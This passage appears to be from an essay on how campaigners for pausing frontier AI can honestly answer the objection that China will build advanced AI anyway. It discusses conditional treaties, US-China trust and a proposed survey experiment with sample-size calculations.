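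The demand answers both the replacement claim and the race claim because nobody has to hold back alone. It doesn't change response efficacy for a one-sided pause, but offers a joint pause instead. Because the promise takes effect only if others agree, it is easy to make but may achieve little. If eight labs each have an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all eight agree is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. The chance that at least six agree is 96 percent, but up to two labs could then continue. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies a threshold to employees instead of labs. Researchers would pledge to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab, including those abroad, signed the same pledge.

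Each government has to believe that the other would stop. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, or it might confirm the suspicion that slowing down is a way to contain China.

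Some Chinese statements are more encouraging. According to Pekingnology, the researcher Zeng Yi said at an event hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders that work on superintelligence should stop for now because nobody has a practical way to keep it safe. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view. Campaigners can truthfully say that influential people in China share their fear, but these statements don't show that China is waiting for an American offer.

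No experiment seems to have tested this reply on AI. The nearest evidence comes from climate experiments by Aklin and colleagues, in which conditional pledges were better at winning support at home than abroad.

### What an honest reply can claim

People who want to answer "China will build it anyway" honestly should concede that someone will probably build advanced AI eventually, that a long pause by the United States alone would give up its lead, and that China has rejected a general slowdown on American terms. They can then reply that a delay of some weeks would probably not end that lead, that rivals have kept limited agreements before, and that inspectors could check the largest training runs more easily than other research. They should also say which measure they are defending, because the case for reporting accidents is much stronger than the case for a verified halt to all frontier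 research.

Campaigners may fear that conceding so much will drive away their audience. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Admitting uncertainty about a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. People accept a range for a statistic more easily than doubt about whether a treaty is possible at all, but the result gives campaigners little reason to feign confidence. False confidence can also lose them supporters later, if people who expected a treaty within a year give up when none appears.

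PauseAI argues that a pause is worth attempting even if it is unlikely. Suppose a treaty would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 10 to 11 percent. The campaign then lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 points, or one in 2,000, which is a great deal if the catastrophe would kill everyone. These numbers are invented, and the argument leaves out that the same effort might have had a much better chance of passing a modest safety law. But the example shows that a person can have a good reason to act without believing that success is likely.

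### An experiment to compare the replies

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment tested messages about an arms race but no replies to them, and *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* suggests that later researchers try more effective formats, such as op-eds and videos. A new experiment could begin by giving every participant the same short account of the dangers of AI. Researchers would then assign people at random to four groups:

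1. A control group reads a neutral text about how chatbots work.
2. A second group reads an official's argument that China will build advanced AI if America slows down, followed by a neutral paragraph.
3. A third group reads the same argument followed by a precedent reply, which describes the 1963 test ban and admits that the arms race continued underground.
4. The last group reads the same argument followed by a conditional-treaty reply, which proposes that America slow down only if China does so too and inspectors can check.

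The neutral text in the first two groups keeps the reading about equally long, so that boredom doesn't look like persuasion.

Participants would then estimate how much an American pause and a joint pause would each reduce the danger (response efficacy), how likely the two countries are to keep an agreement (collective efficacy), and whether a letter to their senator could help (self-efficacy). In separate questions, they would say whether they want each pause and how much they care about the American lead. Half would answer the efficacy questions first and half the preference questions first, because people may adjust later answers to match earlier ones. At the end, everyone could choose to write to a senator, and a second survey a month later would show whether any effect had lasted.

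The groups have to be large because the likely effects are small. If the race message lowers efficacy by 0.2 standard deviations and a reply undoes half of that, the difference between hearing the reply and not hearing it is only 0.1. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, that is five percentage points. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

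The 1.960 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power). The 2 accounts for chance affecting the averages of both groups. Four groups need about 6,280 people in total. To limit the chance of any false alarm across three planned comparisons to 5 percent, the researchers would need about 2,100 people per group. To detect the same 0.1 difference in how well a reply works between two halves of the sample, such as Republicans and Democrats, they would need about 6,280 per group.

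The Social Change Lab project's budget on Manifund covers about 1,600 participants and eight conditions. Even if each country had 1,600 participants, each condition would have about 200 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or larger.

Asking people separately whether a pause would work and whether they want one would show whether the message about a race with China makes them doubt that a pause would work or changes their priorities. The reply that the United States should pause only under a treaty that also binds China should, if it works as intended, raise confidence in a joint pause but not in a pause by the United States alone.

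The researchers should also check whether a reply misleads people. They could ask participants how likely it is that, within five years, the United States and China will sign a binding agreement to slow AI, and compare the answers with those of experienced forecasters. A reply that moves people from despair toward the forecasters' estimate has informed them, but if it moves them far past that estimate, it has persuaded them by giving them false hope. Even a measured difference of zero would be useful, because a sample this large would rule out effects bigger than about 0.07 standard deviations in either direction.
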